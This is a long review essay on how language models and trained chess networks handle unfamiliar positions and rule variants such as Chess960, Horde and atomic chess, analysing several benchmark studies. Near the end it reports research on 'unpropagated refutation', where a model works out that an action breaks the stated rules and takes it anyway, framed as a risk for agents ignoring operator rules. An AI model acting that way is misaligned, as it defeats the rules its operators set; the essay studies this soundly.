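Human experts also depend on familiar positions. In a 1973 experiment, William Chase and Herbert Simon showed players a chess position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. A master remembered far more pieces than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but lost most of that advantage when the pieces were placed at random. The usual explanation is that masters store familiar groups of pieces, called *chunks*, in memory, and a random board contains few of them.

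By this standard, a drop in a model's move quality is unremarkable. Masters also recall patterns, and nobody concludes from their poor memory for random boards that they don't understand chess or don't want to win. If recall is part of ordinary expertise, a model's use of it doesn't show that the model lacks a goal.

Pleiss and colleagues therefore use legality to contrast the models with people. They cite an experiment by Reingold and Sheridan (2023) in which experts and novices looked for checks, with the pieces shown as either the usual symbols or unfamiliar letters. The letters slowed both groups, but their error rates stayed below 1%.

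That experiment changed how the pieces looked and used a much simpler task than choosing a move on a crowded board. Its participants could also see the board. A model that works from a FEN line has to reconstruct the position first, so a person playing blindfold might be a closer comparison. Pleiss and colleagues did not test their positions on human players, and they suggest doing so as a next step.

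### Which changes leave a position's value alone

A second approach controls for difficulty by comparing a position with a copy that looks different but should have the same value. A player that understands the position should evaluate both the same way.

The rules of chess limit which changes to the board preserve a position's value. A left-right mirror swaps the a-file with the h-file, the b-file with the g-file, and so on. Pawns still advance in the same direction and the other pieces move as before, so the value stays the same unless either player still has the right to castle. The mirror puts White's king on d1 instead of e1, and ordinary chess doesn't allow castling from there.

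Rotating a chess position preserves its value only if there are no pawns or castling rights. Pawns move in one direction, so after a half turn they would be heading back towards where they came from. Without pawns or castling rights, every quarter turn and reflection preserves the value.

Exchanging the colours preserves a position's value only if one also flips the board from top to bottom and gives the move to the other side. If a white pawn on its starting square, e2, changes colour without the flip, it becomes a black pawn one step from promotion. After a correct exchange, a score given from White's point of view should keep its size and change its sign.

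In *Beyond Accuracy*, Song, Wang and colleagues (2025) applied these changes to about 3,000 positions and asked six models of late 2025 for a score in centipawns instead of a move. Most positions came from playing random legal moves, and the rotation test used only boards without pawns. In another test, they gave the models the same position in different formats, such as a FEN line and a description in words. The first four columns of figures show the average difference between a model's scores for the two versions of a position, and the last shows the average difference between its scores and Stockfish's on standard positions.

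| Model | Rotation | Mirror | Colour swap | Format | Distance from Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 627 | 196 | 199 | 62 | 330 |
| Kimi K2 Turbo | 726 | 95 | 368 | 36 | 394 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 997 | 235 | 254 | 121 | 443 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 747 | 777 | 261 | 595 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2,531 | 181 | 217 | 48 | 362 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1,047 | 517 | 786 | 476 | 736 |

Song and colleagues call GPT-5.1 a "brittle specialist" that has memorized standard positions, because it came second in accuracy and second to last in overall stability. That verdict depends on the rotation test alone. Across the mirror, colour-swap and format tests, GPT-5.1 had the smallest average difference of the six models, at 149 centipawns compared with 152 for Claude.

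The overall stability score also includes a test that doesn't measure stability. For this test, the researchers chose pairs of positions that are one move apart and look almost the same, but that Stockfish scored very differently. A good judge of chess should also give these positions different scores, yet the study counts a smaller difference as better.

GPT-5.1's large rotation error may partly reflect how people and programs score endings that are already decided. In the study's example, White has a king and rook against a lone king, a forced win however the board is turned. A model could reasonably score that as +500, for the extra rook, or +10,000, for the coming checkmate. If it gave one score before the turn and the other after, the error would be 9,500 centipawns, although both scores correctly indicate a win for White.

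A few extreme answers can't fully explain the differences, since GPT-5.1 gave scores more than 300 centipawns apart in 1,544 cases, compared with 552 for DeepSeek Chat. But 300 centipawns is a small difference in a won ending. Counting how often a model's scores disagreed about which side was winning would be more informative. The researchers define such a measure but publish only average differences and counts of large errors.

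The colour-swap results are the hardest to interpret. The written procedure exchanges the pieces' colours, the castling rights and the side to move, but doesn't mention flipping the board. In one example Stockfish's score goes from +25 to −25, so the program may have flipped it anyway.

The study's most striking case is also doubtful. Black's queen stands on g3, where White's pawns on f2 and h2 can take it. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the position at +8,500 centipawns and the colour-swapped version at −30,000, which Song and colleagues describe as a collapse of 38,500. But the score should change sign when the colours are swapped, because White's win becomes White's loss. The study's own formula for this test gives a discrepancy of 21,500, which is still large, but Gemini got the winner right both times. If the program swapped the colours without flipping the board, the two positions weren't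 equivalent, because black pawns on f2 and h2 capture towards the first row and can't take a queen on g3.

The mirror test gives the clearest evidence. Castling and an uncorrected *en passant* square can invalidate a few pairs, but neither is likely to explain average differences of 517 centipawns for Grok and 747 for Gemini. Those models' scores clearly depended on which side of the board the pieces stood on. Kimi's difference was much smaller, at 95, but still larger than its difference of 36 when only the format changed.

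Even the clean results don't show how these models perform when they reason at length. The researchers switched off Grok's extended reasoning to keep the comparison fair in cost and time, because Grok responded to chess notation with very long and expensive chains of thought. But GPT-5's results in the three-class test suggest that reasoning can make the biggest difference on unfamiliar boards like these.

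The models also varied in how well they recognized impossible positions, such as those with a pawn on the first row or two kings side by side. Of 500 such positions, Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 96.0%, GPT-5.1 90.0%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 79.4% and DeepSeek Chat 44.2%. Gemini did best on this test although its scores were among the least consistent, so a model that recognizes impossible positions well doesn't necessarily give consistent scores.

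### Ordinary chess in late 2026

Language models have improved quickly at ordinary chess. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had 44 models play 30 games each against an opponent that moved at random. The models could ask for a list of legal moves, yet only some of those trained to reason scored above 50%. Reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, and the other models won 0.7%. Against a chess engine, o3 at low reasoning effort earned a rating of about 758 on a scale based on Chess.com, only slightly above the site's average player.

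*ChessArena* (2026) tested 13 models in more than 800 games. None of them beat Maia-1100, a program that plays like a human amateur.

The models of February 2026 differed widely in strength. *Game Arena* had each pair play 40 games and set the rating of the weakest model, DeepSeek V3.2, at 0. On that scale, which doesn't correspond to human ratings, Gemini 3 Pro reached 1,325, o3 1,009, GPT-5.2 933 and Claude Opus 4.5 236. The models were roughly equal in the opening, and the differences emerged in the middle of the game, where remembered openings no longer help. The best-performing Gemini model averaged fewer than 0.2 retries per game for illegal or badly formatted moves, while DeepSeek V3.2 averaged more than five.

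Epoch AI's puzzles are closer to a test of unfamiliar positions. They come from games that begin with six random moves by each side, after which Stockfish plays on at varying strengths. Each puzzle has a single best move. In December 2025 the best model found fewer than 40% of these moves. Five human players tried samples of 20 puzzles. Two players, rated 2400 and 2035, scored 75%, one rated 2265 scored 50%, and one rated 1700 scored 47%.

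By October 2026, two general-purpose models played at the level of a strong amateur, though they still trailed Princeton's specialist chess model, Queen, by several hundred rating points. Queen plays that well only because it uses a network taken from Leela Chess Zero. According to Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026), Queen's language model rates 514 without that network and lost all 32 of its games. The general-purpose models are therefore far stronger than Queen's language model alone.

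No one seems to have repeated the three-class test on these newer models. The best result so far on randomly placed pieces is still the one GPT-5 achieved at moderate effort in autumn 2025, and most of its illegal moves there came from mishandling checks.

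## Chess networks with known training data on Chess960 and Horde

Outsiders can't be sure that a position or a variant is new to a commercial language model. A position missing from a database of master games could still appear in a forum post. Researchers can remove this doubt by training a small network themselves. They can search the training data, delete every position of a certain kind, and test the trained network on those positions.

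In *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) used Chess960 and Horde to test a network trained only to copy a chess engine's moves. The network is a transformer, like today's language models, but it was not trained on natural language. It takes a position written as a FEN line and outputs a move, so nobody can tell it that the rules have changed. The study is therefore a good test of what carries over from ordinary chess, but not of whether a player follows new instructions.

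### Learning to copy Stockfish

The training data come from ChessBench, a dataset that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues built from 10 million Lichess games and described in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). In each position, Stockfish 16 spent 50 milliseconds on every legal move and estimated the chance of winning after it. The move with the highest estimate became the correct answer.

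Mészáros and colleagues trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict these answers, a method called *behavioural cloning*. The network gives a probability to each of 1,968 conceivable moves without trying out continuations, and the researchers take the most probable move. They don't filter out illegal moves, so the network can only play legally if it has learned to.

Ruoss and colleagues got stronger play by training a network of the same size to estimate the value of every legal move instead of cloning moves. It earned a Lichess rating of 2,299 against other programs and 2,895 against people. When they compared the two methods in smaller networks, the network trained to predict values solved 83.3% of puzzles and the cloned network solved 65.7%. The cloned network's modest ratings therefore don't show the limit of what a transformer can learn about chess.

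Before training, Mészáros and colleagues removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions because only pawn promotion can produce them. Examples include boards with three white queens, or with two bishops of the same player on squares of the same colour. They then tested two abilities on boards of this and other unfamiliar kinds. *Rule extrapolation* means making legal moves in positions unlike any in the training data. *Strategy adaptation* means making good moves, not just legal ones, when learned strategies no longer fit.

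### Legal moves on unfamiliar boards

The first two rows of the table cover kinds of position found in the network's training data, which contained nothing like the positions in the other rows. The last row covers an artificial set in which White has 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights against a lone king. Each set has about 1,000 positions.

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | In Stockfish's top ten |
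|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Games with extra pieces | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Games with same-colour bishops | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Many knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

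The network extrapolated the rules well. Even with fifteen knights on the board, it usually followed each piece's movement rules. Some of these boards are less strange than they look, because a third queen moves like the first. But a network that had only stored whole positions would have had no match for these boards, so it must have learned rules that apply to individual pieces.

The network's mistakes often involved the safety of its own king. All four illegal moves in the puzzles with promoted pieces involved a pinned piece, one that can't move without exposing its king to capture. The network made this mistake in only 4 of the 342 positions that contained a pinned piece. GPT-5 had far more trouble with a related rule, that a player in check must get out of it, when the pieces were placed randomly.

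The network's task with Chess960 positions was easier than GPT-4's task with swapped knights and bishops, because the network received the actual board, while GPT-4 had to work out the board from a description and then follow four moves on it.

Early in training, the network stopped choosing moves for the opponent's pieces. It then learned to choose legal moves on familiar boards and, shortly afterward, on unfamiliar ones.

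### Why agreement with Stockfish is hard to interpret

The other columns measure strategy by how often the network agreed with Stockfish 17. This works well for puzzles, which normally have a single good move. The network did only slightly worse on puzzles with unfamiliar pieces, finding the first move in 67.7% of them, compared with 70.5% of ordinary puzzles, and the whole solution in 54.7%, compared with 58.8%.

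Elsewhere, low agreement with Stockfish can be misleading. On game positions, agreement fell from 56.3% to about 30% when there were extra pieces, but a player with three queens usually has many ways to win. In the training data, Ruoss and colleagues counted every forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, and broke ties between moves arbitrarily. The network therefore learned from partly arbitrary answers in won positions and may disagree with Stockfish without playing badly. The same applies to the boards full of knights and rooks. By a rough count, White has 50 to 100 legal moves on many of them, so 2.0% is about what random legal moves would score, but nearly all of those moves keep a winning position.

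High agreement can also mislead. From a shuffled starting position, White has at most 20 legal moves, or 12 excluding one-square pawn moves, which good players seldom open with. A player choosing randomly among those 12 would often pick one of Stockfish's top ten, so 88.8% agreement is not impressive.

In the 959 Chess960 positions, the network's first move was to advance the d-pawn or the c-pawn two squares 695 times (72%). Stockfish chose one of these two moves 28% of the time and varied its choice much more with the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to make these moves out of habit, regardless of which pieces stand behind the pawns. The habit may do little harm to its play, because several first moves are usually about equally good.

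### KinGPT and the limits of puzzle scores

Tang trained KinGPT partly to test some developers' claims that good puzzle scores are evidence that a language model understands chess. The 25-million-parameter model outscored the much larger ChessGPT on checkmate puzzles. Tang also compared it with C1-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model that writes out its reasoning before it moves. Across 20 types of puzzle, KinGPT found the right first move 70.3% of the time and C1-4B 53.6%. C1-4B's test puzzles were not public, so the two models were tested on different samples and the size of the gap is uncertain.

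KinGPT has three versions. Tang trained the first on 13.3 million puzzle positions, and it found the best move in 81.7% of the test positions. The second, trained on 54,681 positions from games between Stockfish and weakened copies of itself, found the best move in 2.2% and made a legal move in only 28.3%. The third, trained on both collections, did slightly better than the first.

The second version had less than a two-hundredth as many positions to learn from as the first, so comparing the two does not show that only puzzles teach a model to solve puzzles. The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues learned from about half a billion positions in ordinary games and found the first move in 70.5% of ordinary puzzles. Training on enough games can evidently produce this skill.

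KinGPT's success makes a high puzzle score weak evidence of wider understanding, but it doesn't show that the larger models lack it. Those models trained on broader material, and their scores depend heavily on the test procedure. When Tang gave ChessGPT's base version ten attempts at each position instead of one, the share it solved more than doubled, to 58.7%. Ten attempts is a lenient standard, but the result suggests that the model often gave the right move a fair probability without ranking it first.

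Tang's brittleness tests varied the prompts, the feedback and the number of attempts, but not the rules of chess, so they can't show how KinGPT or the larger models would play a variant.

### Full games of Chess960

Mészáros and colleagues' network showed a weakness in whole games that it had not shown on the unfamiliar puzzles. In tournaments, it played 100 games against each of the five weakest settings of Stockfish, which blunder on purpose to different degrees. It also played people and programs on Lichess.

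| | Standard chess | Chess960 | Horde |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal moves in the tournament | 99.92% | 99.36% | 95.96% |
| Place among six players | 3rd | 5th | 6th |
| Tournament score | 61% | 36% | 15% |
| Lichess rating | 1550 | 1571 | 1178 |
| Share of Lichess players below it | 48.5% | 42.9% | 8.4% |

In Chess960, the network's score against the same engines fell from 61% to 36%, probably because it had learned to judge moves from boards arranged in the usual way. Stockfish depends less on such learned habits because it calculates the consequences of moves in each position. A wrong goal can't explain the network's drop, because checkmate wins in both games. Misreading the board can't explain much of it either, since more than 99% of the network's moves were still legal.

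The true drop may be larger, because the Chess960 games began only after full-strength Stockfish had played ten moves for each side. The tournament therefore skipped the opening, where the board looks strangest. This may also be why the network made legal moves more often in the tournament than in the starting positions, where 96.5% of its moves were legal.

On Lichess, by contrast, the network's ratings in standard chess and Chess960 were almost equal. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human players also rely on remembered patterns and openings, and so get weaker in Chess960 just as the network does. This fits psychologists' findings on chess masters' memory, but the Lichess games are weak evidence for it. The network faced people in only 14% of the standard games and 57% of the Chess960 games, and its average opponent was rated 1572 in standard chess and 2041 in Chess960. Each variant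 also has its own pool of players, so a rating of 1571 in one does not represent the same strength as 1571 in another.

The network has one handicap unrelated to variants. A game is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but a FEN line doesn't include earlier positions, so the network can't detect repetition. It drew 41% of its standard games on Lichess.

The 2026 conference version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, stresses the same contrast between rules and strategy, calling the network's grasp of the rules "robust" and its strategic reasoning "more limited".

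### Horde, where one side has no king

In Horde, Black has the usual pieces in the usual places. White has 36 pawns and nothing else:

```
r  n  b  q  k  b  n  r
p  p  p  p  p  p  p  p
.  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
.  P  P  .  .  P  P  .
P  P  P  P  P  P  P  P
P  P  P  P  P  P  P  P
P  P  P  P  P  P  P  P
P  P  P  P  P  P  P  P
```

In Horde, White wins by checkmating the black king, as in ordinary chess. White has no king, so Black wins by capturing every white piece. Horde is therefore a goal-preserving change for White, though with a very unusual army, and a goal-altering change for Black. Mészáros and colleagues define strategy adaptation for unchanged rules and a changed starting position, so their definition doesn't cover Black's side of Horde.

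The network moved legally 94.74% of the time as White and 97.18% as Black. Those rates are high for a board like this, but if errors were independent, the overall rate of 95.96% would mean at least one attempted illegal move in about four out of five 40-move games. At the standard-chess rate, it would happen in about one game in thirty.

The network finished last in the Horde tournament. The researchers write that it won 31 of 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but the second figure doesn't match their table of results. Its opponents won 205 of the 250 games it played as Black, and no game was drawn, so it won 45. The 76 is its total for both colours, which is consistent with the published score of 15% over 500 games.

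This correction matters because the researchers argue that the network plays better with ordinary pieces and a new goal than with 36 pawns and the usual goal. With 45 wins against 31, the difference is much smaller. Black also has an advantage in this tournament whoever is playing, and won 613 of the 1,000 games the engines played among themselves. The network's slightly better results as Black are about what that advantage would produce, so they don't show that it adapted to the new goal.

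Mészáros and colleagues also observe that the network, playing Black, treats captures as valuable. This helps in Horde, but it generally helps in ordinary chess too, so a player unaware of the new goal would still capture many of the pawns, and sometimes all of them.

The network's input has no place for an instruction, so it could only infer the new goal from the missing king. Its poor play as Black is evidence that copying Stockfish doesn't teach a network to win at Horde, but not that the network failed to follow a stated goal.

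### A player that searches for a fixed goal

Ordinary Stockfish can't play Horde because it is built around checkmate, and in Horde one side has no king. For the Horde tournament, the researchers replaced it with Fairy-Stockfish, a related program that supports many variants.

Stockfish is a very clear case of goal-directed play, since it compares possible continuations and chooses a move for its predicted result. Yet it fails when someone changes the goal. A system's failure at an altered game with a new goal therefore doesn't prove that it never pursued a goal, because the original goal may be a fixed part of the system.

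Ordinary Stockfish doesn't play Horde at all, so King of the Hill is a better example. It has the same pieces and starting position as ordinary chess, but a player can also win by moving the king to one of the four central squares. Ordinary Stockfish could analyse any position that arose before the game was over. It would search skilfully for checkmate but take no account of an enemy king about to reach the centre. An observer who saw only its losses might think that it was repeating memorized moves.

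This excuse is weaker for language models than for Stockfish, because an experimenter can tell a language model the new goal in words and check that it can apply the rule. If the model then plays for the old goal, it has at least failed to use information that it had.

### Training AlphaZero again for each set of rules

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, learns chess by playing against itself. Its network takes a position *s* and produces two things,

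(**p**, *v*) = *f*(*s*),

where **p** gives a probability to each move worth considering and *v* is the expected result, between −1 for a loss and +1 for a win. A search then uses both to explore continuations. The goal enters through the results of the practice games, so a programmer can change it by changing which games count as wins.

In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) studied nine altered versions of chess, training a new AlphaZero from scratch for each. The study shows how much good play changes when the rules do. The researchers didn't test the original AlphaZero under the new rules, so the study doesn't show how badly it would have played.

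One measure is the value of the pieces. For each version, the researchers took 10,000 games and fitted the formula

predicted result = tanh(*w* · *d*),

where *d* lists how many more pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens one player has than the other, and *w* holds the weights that best predict who won. Dividing by the weight of a pawn gives the familiar scale on which a pawn is worth 1.

| Version | Knight | Bishop | Rook | Queen |
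|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 3.05 | 3.33 | 5.63 | 9.50 |
| Stalemate counts as a win | 2.95 | 3.13 | 4.76 | 8.96 |
| Pawns may always move two squares | 2.25 | 2.46 | 3.58 | 7.12 |
| Pawns may also move sideways | 1.80 | 1.98 | 2.99 | 5.92 |

If pawns can move sideways, a knight is worth slightly less than two pawns. Giving up a knight for two pawns is normally a mistake in chess, but under this rule it is a roughly even trade. The goal is still checkmate, so a player who kept the old piece values would misjudge such trades even while pursuing the right goal.

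The only version in the study that alters the goal, by making stalemate a win, changed play much less than letting pawns move sideways did. Tomašev and colleagues measured how poorly one version's network predicts the opening moves that another prefers. The distance from ordinary chess was about 2.6 when stalemate wins and 24.2 when pawns can move sideways. This measure covers only the opening, and Vladimir Kramnik, the former world champion who worked on the study, judged that the stalemate rule mainly affects endgames. Still, the comparison shows that changing the goal can demand much less new strategy than a change that leaves the goal alone. An experimenter who compared scores on the two kinds of change could easily mistake an effect of the amount of relearning for an effect of the goal.

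In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*, Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) ran the test that the AlphaZero study left out. They trained AlphaZero-style networks on one version of a board game, then had them play another version, without further training, against networks trained on that version. Moving to a larger board often worked well, and some transferred networks won nearly every game. When the winning condition changed, they rarely won.

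One of these games was Hex, where a player wins by connecting two opposite sides of the board with a chain of pieces. In Misère Hex, completing the chain loses. A network receives nearly the same input in both games, but *General Board Game Concepts* (2021) notes that neither its move preferences nor its evaluations transfer well, although some learned features can still be useful. These networks learned by playing to win, so their failure is further evidence that purposeful training can produce a player with a fixed goal. However, networks also did badly in most cases when the shape of the board changed and the goal stayed the same.

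### Rules of thumb that change sign

A player can also know the rules and pursue the right goal but still judge positions badly. In *EngineLab*, Gu and Yuan (2026) isolated this problem by building many simple chess programs and entering them in tournaments under seven sets of rules. The code repository (published by tianyi-gu) lists the rule sets as standard chess, atomic chess, antichess, King of the Hill, Three-Check, Chess960 and Horde.

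Each program looks a limited number of moves ahead using the correct rules and recognizes any win it reaches. If it stops before the game ends, it scores the position using a few features, such as material, control of the centre and the safety of its king. The programs differ only in which features they use.

Gu and Yuan measured the importance of a feature with the Banzhaf power index, which averages how much it adds to different combinations of the other features. Programs generally do better with a feature whose value is positive and worse with one whose value is negative. Six of the eleven features changed sign between variants, and the most valuable feature differed in five of the seven. Antichess, where a player wins by losing every piece, illustrates how this can happen. A program that counts extra pieces as an advantage will hold on to them until it is close enough to the end of the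 game to calculate that this loses.

In chess, every player has to stop searching before the end of the game and judge unfinished positions by rules of thumb. A language model that understood a new goal perfectly could therefore still lose because it judged those positions by the standards of ordinary chess. This problem doesn't show up in small games. In a tic-tac-toe position with five free cells, for example, a player can search to the end and needs only the rules and the goal.

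Gu and Yuan also used a learning program that tries different strategies and gradually favours the ones that win. They started it on each variant with what it had learned on another, for all 42 ordered pairs. This earlier learning helped between similar variants, but it was reliably worse than starting with none when the earlier variant had an inverted goal.

Finally, Gu and Yuan gave GPT-4o descriptions of the rules and asked it to rank the features by importance. Its rankings had a correlation of +0.08 with the measured ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They attribute this to overreliance on standard chess, which may be right, but guessing would also produce a correlation near zero. The measured rankings also come from weak programs that look only a few moves ahead, and a stronger player might value the features differently. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may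 better predict which strategies a rule change favours.

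## Atomic chess, where the usual best move becomes a blunder

Atomic chess was one of the seven rule sets in Gu and Yuan's tournaments. The pieces start and move as in standard chess, but every capture causes an explosion. Under the rules in Lichess' *Atomic*, a capture removes the captured piece, the piece that made the capture, and everything on the eight surrounding squares except pawns. A player wins by checkmate or by catching the enemy king in an explosion.

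A king can't capture anything, because it would die in the explosion, and no player may blow up their own king. A player in check can ignore the check if their next move blows up the enemy king. *Rules of atomic* adds that the two kings may stand next to each other, and that neither can be in check while they do, since capturing one would also destroy the other.

Atomic chess is a borderline case of a goal-altering change because it adds a way to win. Someone who thinks the goal of ordinary chess is to eliminate the enemy king could call it goal-preserving. In many positions, the larger difference is what a capture does to the board, so a bad move may have nothing to do with the goal.

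### A free knight that costs a queen

In this position it is White's turn. Capitals are White's pieces.

```
8   .  .  .  .  .  .  k  .
7   .  .  .  .  .  p  p  p
6   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
5   .  .  .  n  .  .  .  .
4   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
3   .  .  .  .  .  .  .  .
2   .  .  .  .  .  P  P  P
1   .  .  .  Q  .  .  K  .
    a  b  c  d  e  f  g  h
```

In ordinary chess, White's queen should take the knight on d5. Nothing defends the knight, so White gains a piece and threatens checkmate on Black's back row.

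In atomic chess, the same capture removes the queen along with the knight, so White loses about nine pawns' worth of material for three, and each side has only a king and three pawns left. White also misses a forced win by moving the queen to h5, which achieves very little in ordinary chess. From there the queen threatens to take the pawn on f7 or the one on h7, and either capture would blow up the king on g8. No pawn move stops both captures. If the king moves to f8, the capture on f7 still reaches it, and if it moves to h8, the capture on h7 does.

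A move that is bad in ordinary chess can also win in atomic chess. *Atomar Chess*, a page about a related variant, notes that after 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Ne5 Ne4, White can win immediately by taking the pawn on f7 or d7, because both stand next to the black king. In ordinary chess, either capture gives away a knight for a pawn.

### Two hundred positions under two sets of rules

At the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, Co and Konuganti presented *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, which tests models on 200 positions from Lichess, half from ordinary games and half from atomic games. In every position, the best move under ordinary rules is a severe blunder under atomic rules. These are *prior-conflict positions*, because a model's prior (what it learned from ordinary chess) favours a move that is bad in atomic chess.

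The researchers presented the study in several versions, each with a different emphasis. Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization* explains the selection. It uses a measure named *variant divergence*, which captures how strongly the two sets of rules disagree about a position. In effect, this is

divergence = W(best atomic move) − W(best ordinary move),

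where W is the mover's percentage chance of winning after the move, under atomic rules. In the position above, W is close to 100 after the queen goes to h5 and about 50 after it takes the knight, so the divergence is about 50. An experimenter can make the test harder by keeping only positions with a higher divergence.

Each model chose moves in the same positions under both sets of rules. In Co and Konuganti's *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess*, the version written for researchers who study AI agents, the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads first) states the atomic rule word for word. The model submits its move through a tool call, a structured command to another program. Both games use the same move notation, so taking the knight is d1d5 in either.

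The board and its FEN line are the same here under standard and atomic rules, whereas Pleiss and colleagues compared familiar positions with unfamiliar ones. A position can still be harder under one set of rules than the other, because each set leads to different continuations.

### Measuring the loss in winning chances

The study measures mistakes by how much they reduce the chance of winning. Lichess explains why this can be better than counting centipawns. Losing 300 centipawns is a major blunder in a level position, but makes almost no difference in one that is already won. Lichess therefore converts an engine's evaluation *c*, in centipawns, into a winning chance:

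Win% = 50 + 50 × (2 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208*c*)) − 1)

A level position gives a 50% chance of winning, an advantage of 300 centipawns about 75%, 600 about 90%, and 900 about 96%. Losing 300 centipawns therefore lowers that chance by about 25 percentage points from a level position, but by only about 6 from a lead of 900. The *Win% loss* of a move is the mover's winning chance before the move minus the chance after it.

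Co and Konuganti describe their Win% scale as calibrated. If it is the Lichess curve, it was calibrated on ordinary chess. *Lichess Game Analysis Model* (2022) fitted that curve to 75,000 data points from games in which both players were rated at least 2300. The same engine score might mean a different winning chance in atomic chess, which could shift the comparison somewhat. This matters less for the worst blunders, because they turn a clear win into a clear loss on any reasonable scale.

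### Larger losses under atomic rules

The study tested Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two leading models of early 2026. Their average Win% loss was 2.1 to 4.6 times higher under atomic rules than under ordinary rules. The abstracts don't include the averages themselves or a separate score for each model. A ratio of 3 could mean a loss of 6 points instead of 2, or 60 instead of 20, so the ratios don't show how badly the models played.

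Higher reasoning effort narrowed the gap but didn't close it. Co and Konuganti's *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs* attributes at least part of the narrowing to a smaller loss under atomic rules. Extra reasoning therefore helped the models apply a rule that contradicted their habits, whereas in inverse scaling, more capable models do worse on such a task.

When the researchers removed the statement of the atomic rule, performance collapsed. This shows that the statement had been preventing many of the blunders, though the collapse is not in itself a failure, since a model that hasn't been given the rule has good reason to play ordinary chess. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model loses an average of 8 points under ordinary rules, 25 under atomic rules, and 60 under atomic rules that it hasn't read. The ratio of atomic to ordinary loss would be about 3,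 which is within the published range, but reading the rule would have prevented 35 of the 52 extra points, or about two-thirds. A model can therefore do much worse at atomic chess than at ordinary chess and still make considerable use of the rule.

The models' play did not visibly differ between the two sets of rules when the researchers left the positions unfiltered. This is evidence against the models being much worse at atomic chess in general. They seem to have trouble mainly in the kinds of positions the filter selects for, where the two games call for different moves or where mistakes in atomic chess are especially damaging.

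### Refuting a move and then playing it

In some of the errors, which Co and Konuganti call *unpropagated refutation*, the model correctly works out that a move is bad under the atomic rules and then plays it anyway. In the position above, it would write that taking the knight also destroys White's queen, and then submit d1d5. The researchers identified this pattern by reading the models' reasoning. The benchmark version of the study describes it as the main way models failed to combine the new rule with their choice of move.

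A model that makes such an error knows the rule and reads the board correctly, at least around the capture, but doesn't act on that information. The researchers see this as a risk for AI agents, since an agent might recognize that an action breaks its operator's rules and take it anyway.

Similar errors occur when no familiar rule has changed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes three cases in which a model moving around a grid correctly reported that a direction was blocked and then chose that direction. *PaperGuide* (2026) used a task in which a model scores three options and should pick the one with the highest score. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small older model, identified the best option in 13.7% of steps and picked it in 41.6% of those steps.

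A model can also choose a move in ordinary chess that its own analysis has already shown to lose material. *D-Skill* (2026) lists this as a common pitfall in its written advice for models that solve chess puzzles. The error therefore does not require a conflict with the usual rules, though such a conflict could make it more frequent. To test this, an experimenter could give a model the same positions under each set of rules and count how often it plays a move it has refuted.

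*Agent Plasticity* (2026) documents a related case where the cause is visible. GPT-5.5 built up notes and code to help it play ordinary chess, including a rule against capturing a pawn on e5 early with a knight if the opponent could take the knight. But the model had also written an opening book, a list of prepared moves, and its program consulted the book before checking the rule. The program therefore kept choosing the forbidden capture, which worsened the model's position by 263 centipawns in one game that it went on to lose. A habit inside a language model might similarly override a correct analysis, but researchers can't find it by reading a program.

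*Reason to Rote* offers some evidence that a language model can work through a problem correctly and still give a memorized answer. The researchers trained models on sums and simple relational questions, some with deliberately wrong answers. Even when the models gave a wrong answer they had memorized, they still computed the correct intermediate results internally. However, learning wrong answers to particular sums is quite different from learning general habits in chess.

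### How far to trust the written reasoning

Other studies suggest caution about calling an error an unpropagated refutation. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), agents almost always carried out the decision they stated. An automatic method had made mismatches between decision and action look roughly ten times as common as they were, because it often mistook an option the agent had mentioned in passing for its conclusion. Co and Konuganti read the reasoning themselves, which should avoid the crudest of these mistakes, but they would still need to distinguish moves the model finally rejected from moves it rejected at first but later preferred. A model might also play a move it knows is bad because it wrongly thinks every alternative is worse, in which case it would still be acting on its analysis.

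*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) found a strong link between reasoning and action in small Qwen models. In one test, a file's lock changed once before the model had to act. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked, as if the change had not happened. When it reasoned first, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. Written reasoning helped the model override outdated information, which is roughly what the atomic rule requires. But tracking one lock is much easier than choosing a chess move, and these models are far smaller than the ones Co and Konuganti tested.

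A model's explanation can also be a poor guide to how it chose a move. Parfenova (2026), in *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, asked models to explain their moves in endgame puzzles. Llama-3.3-70B then tried to guess GPT-4.1-mini's move. It succeeded 68.0% of the time with the full explanation, but only 7.3% when mentions of the move were masked, barely more than the 4.7% from the board alone, so the explanations identified the move mainly by naming it. This result may not carry over to the long reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, because it comes from an older model's short explanations.

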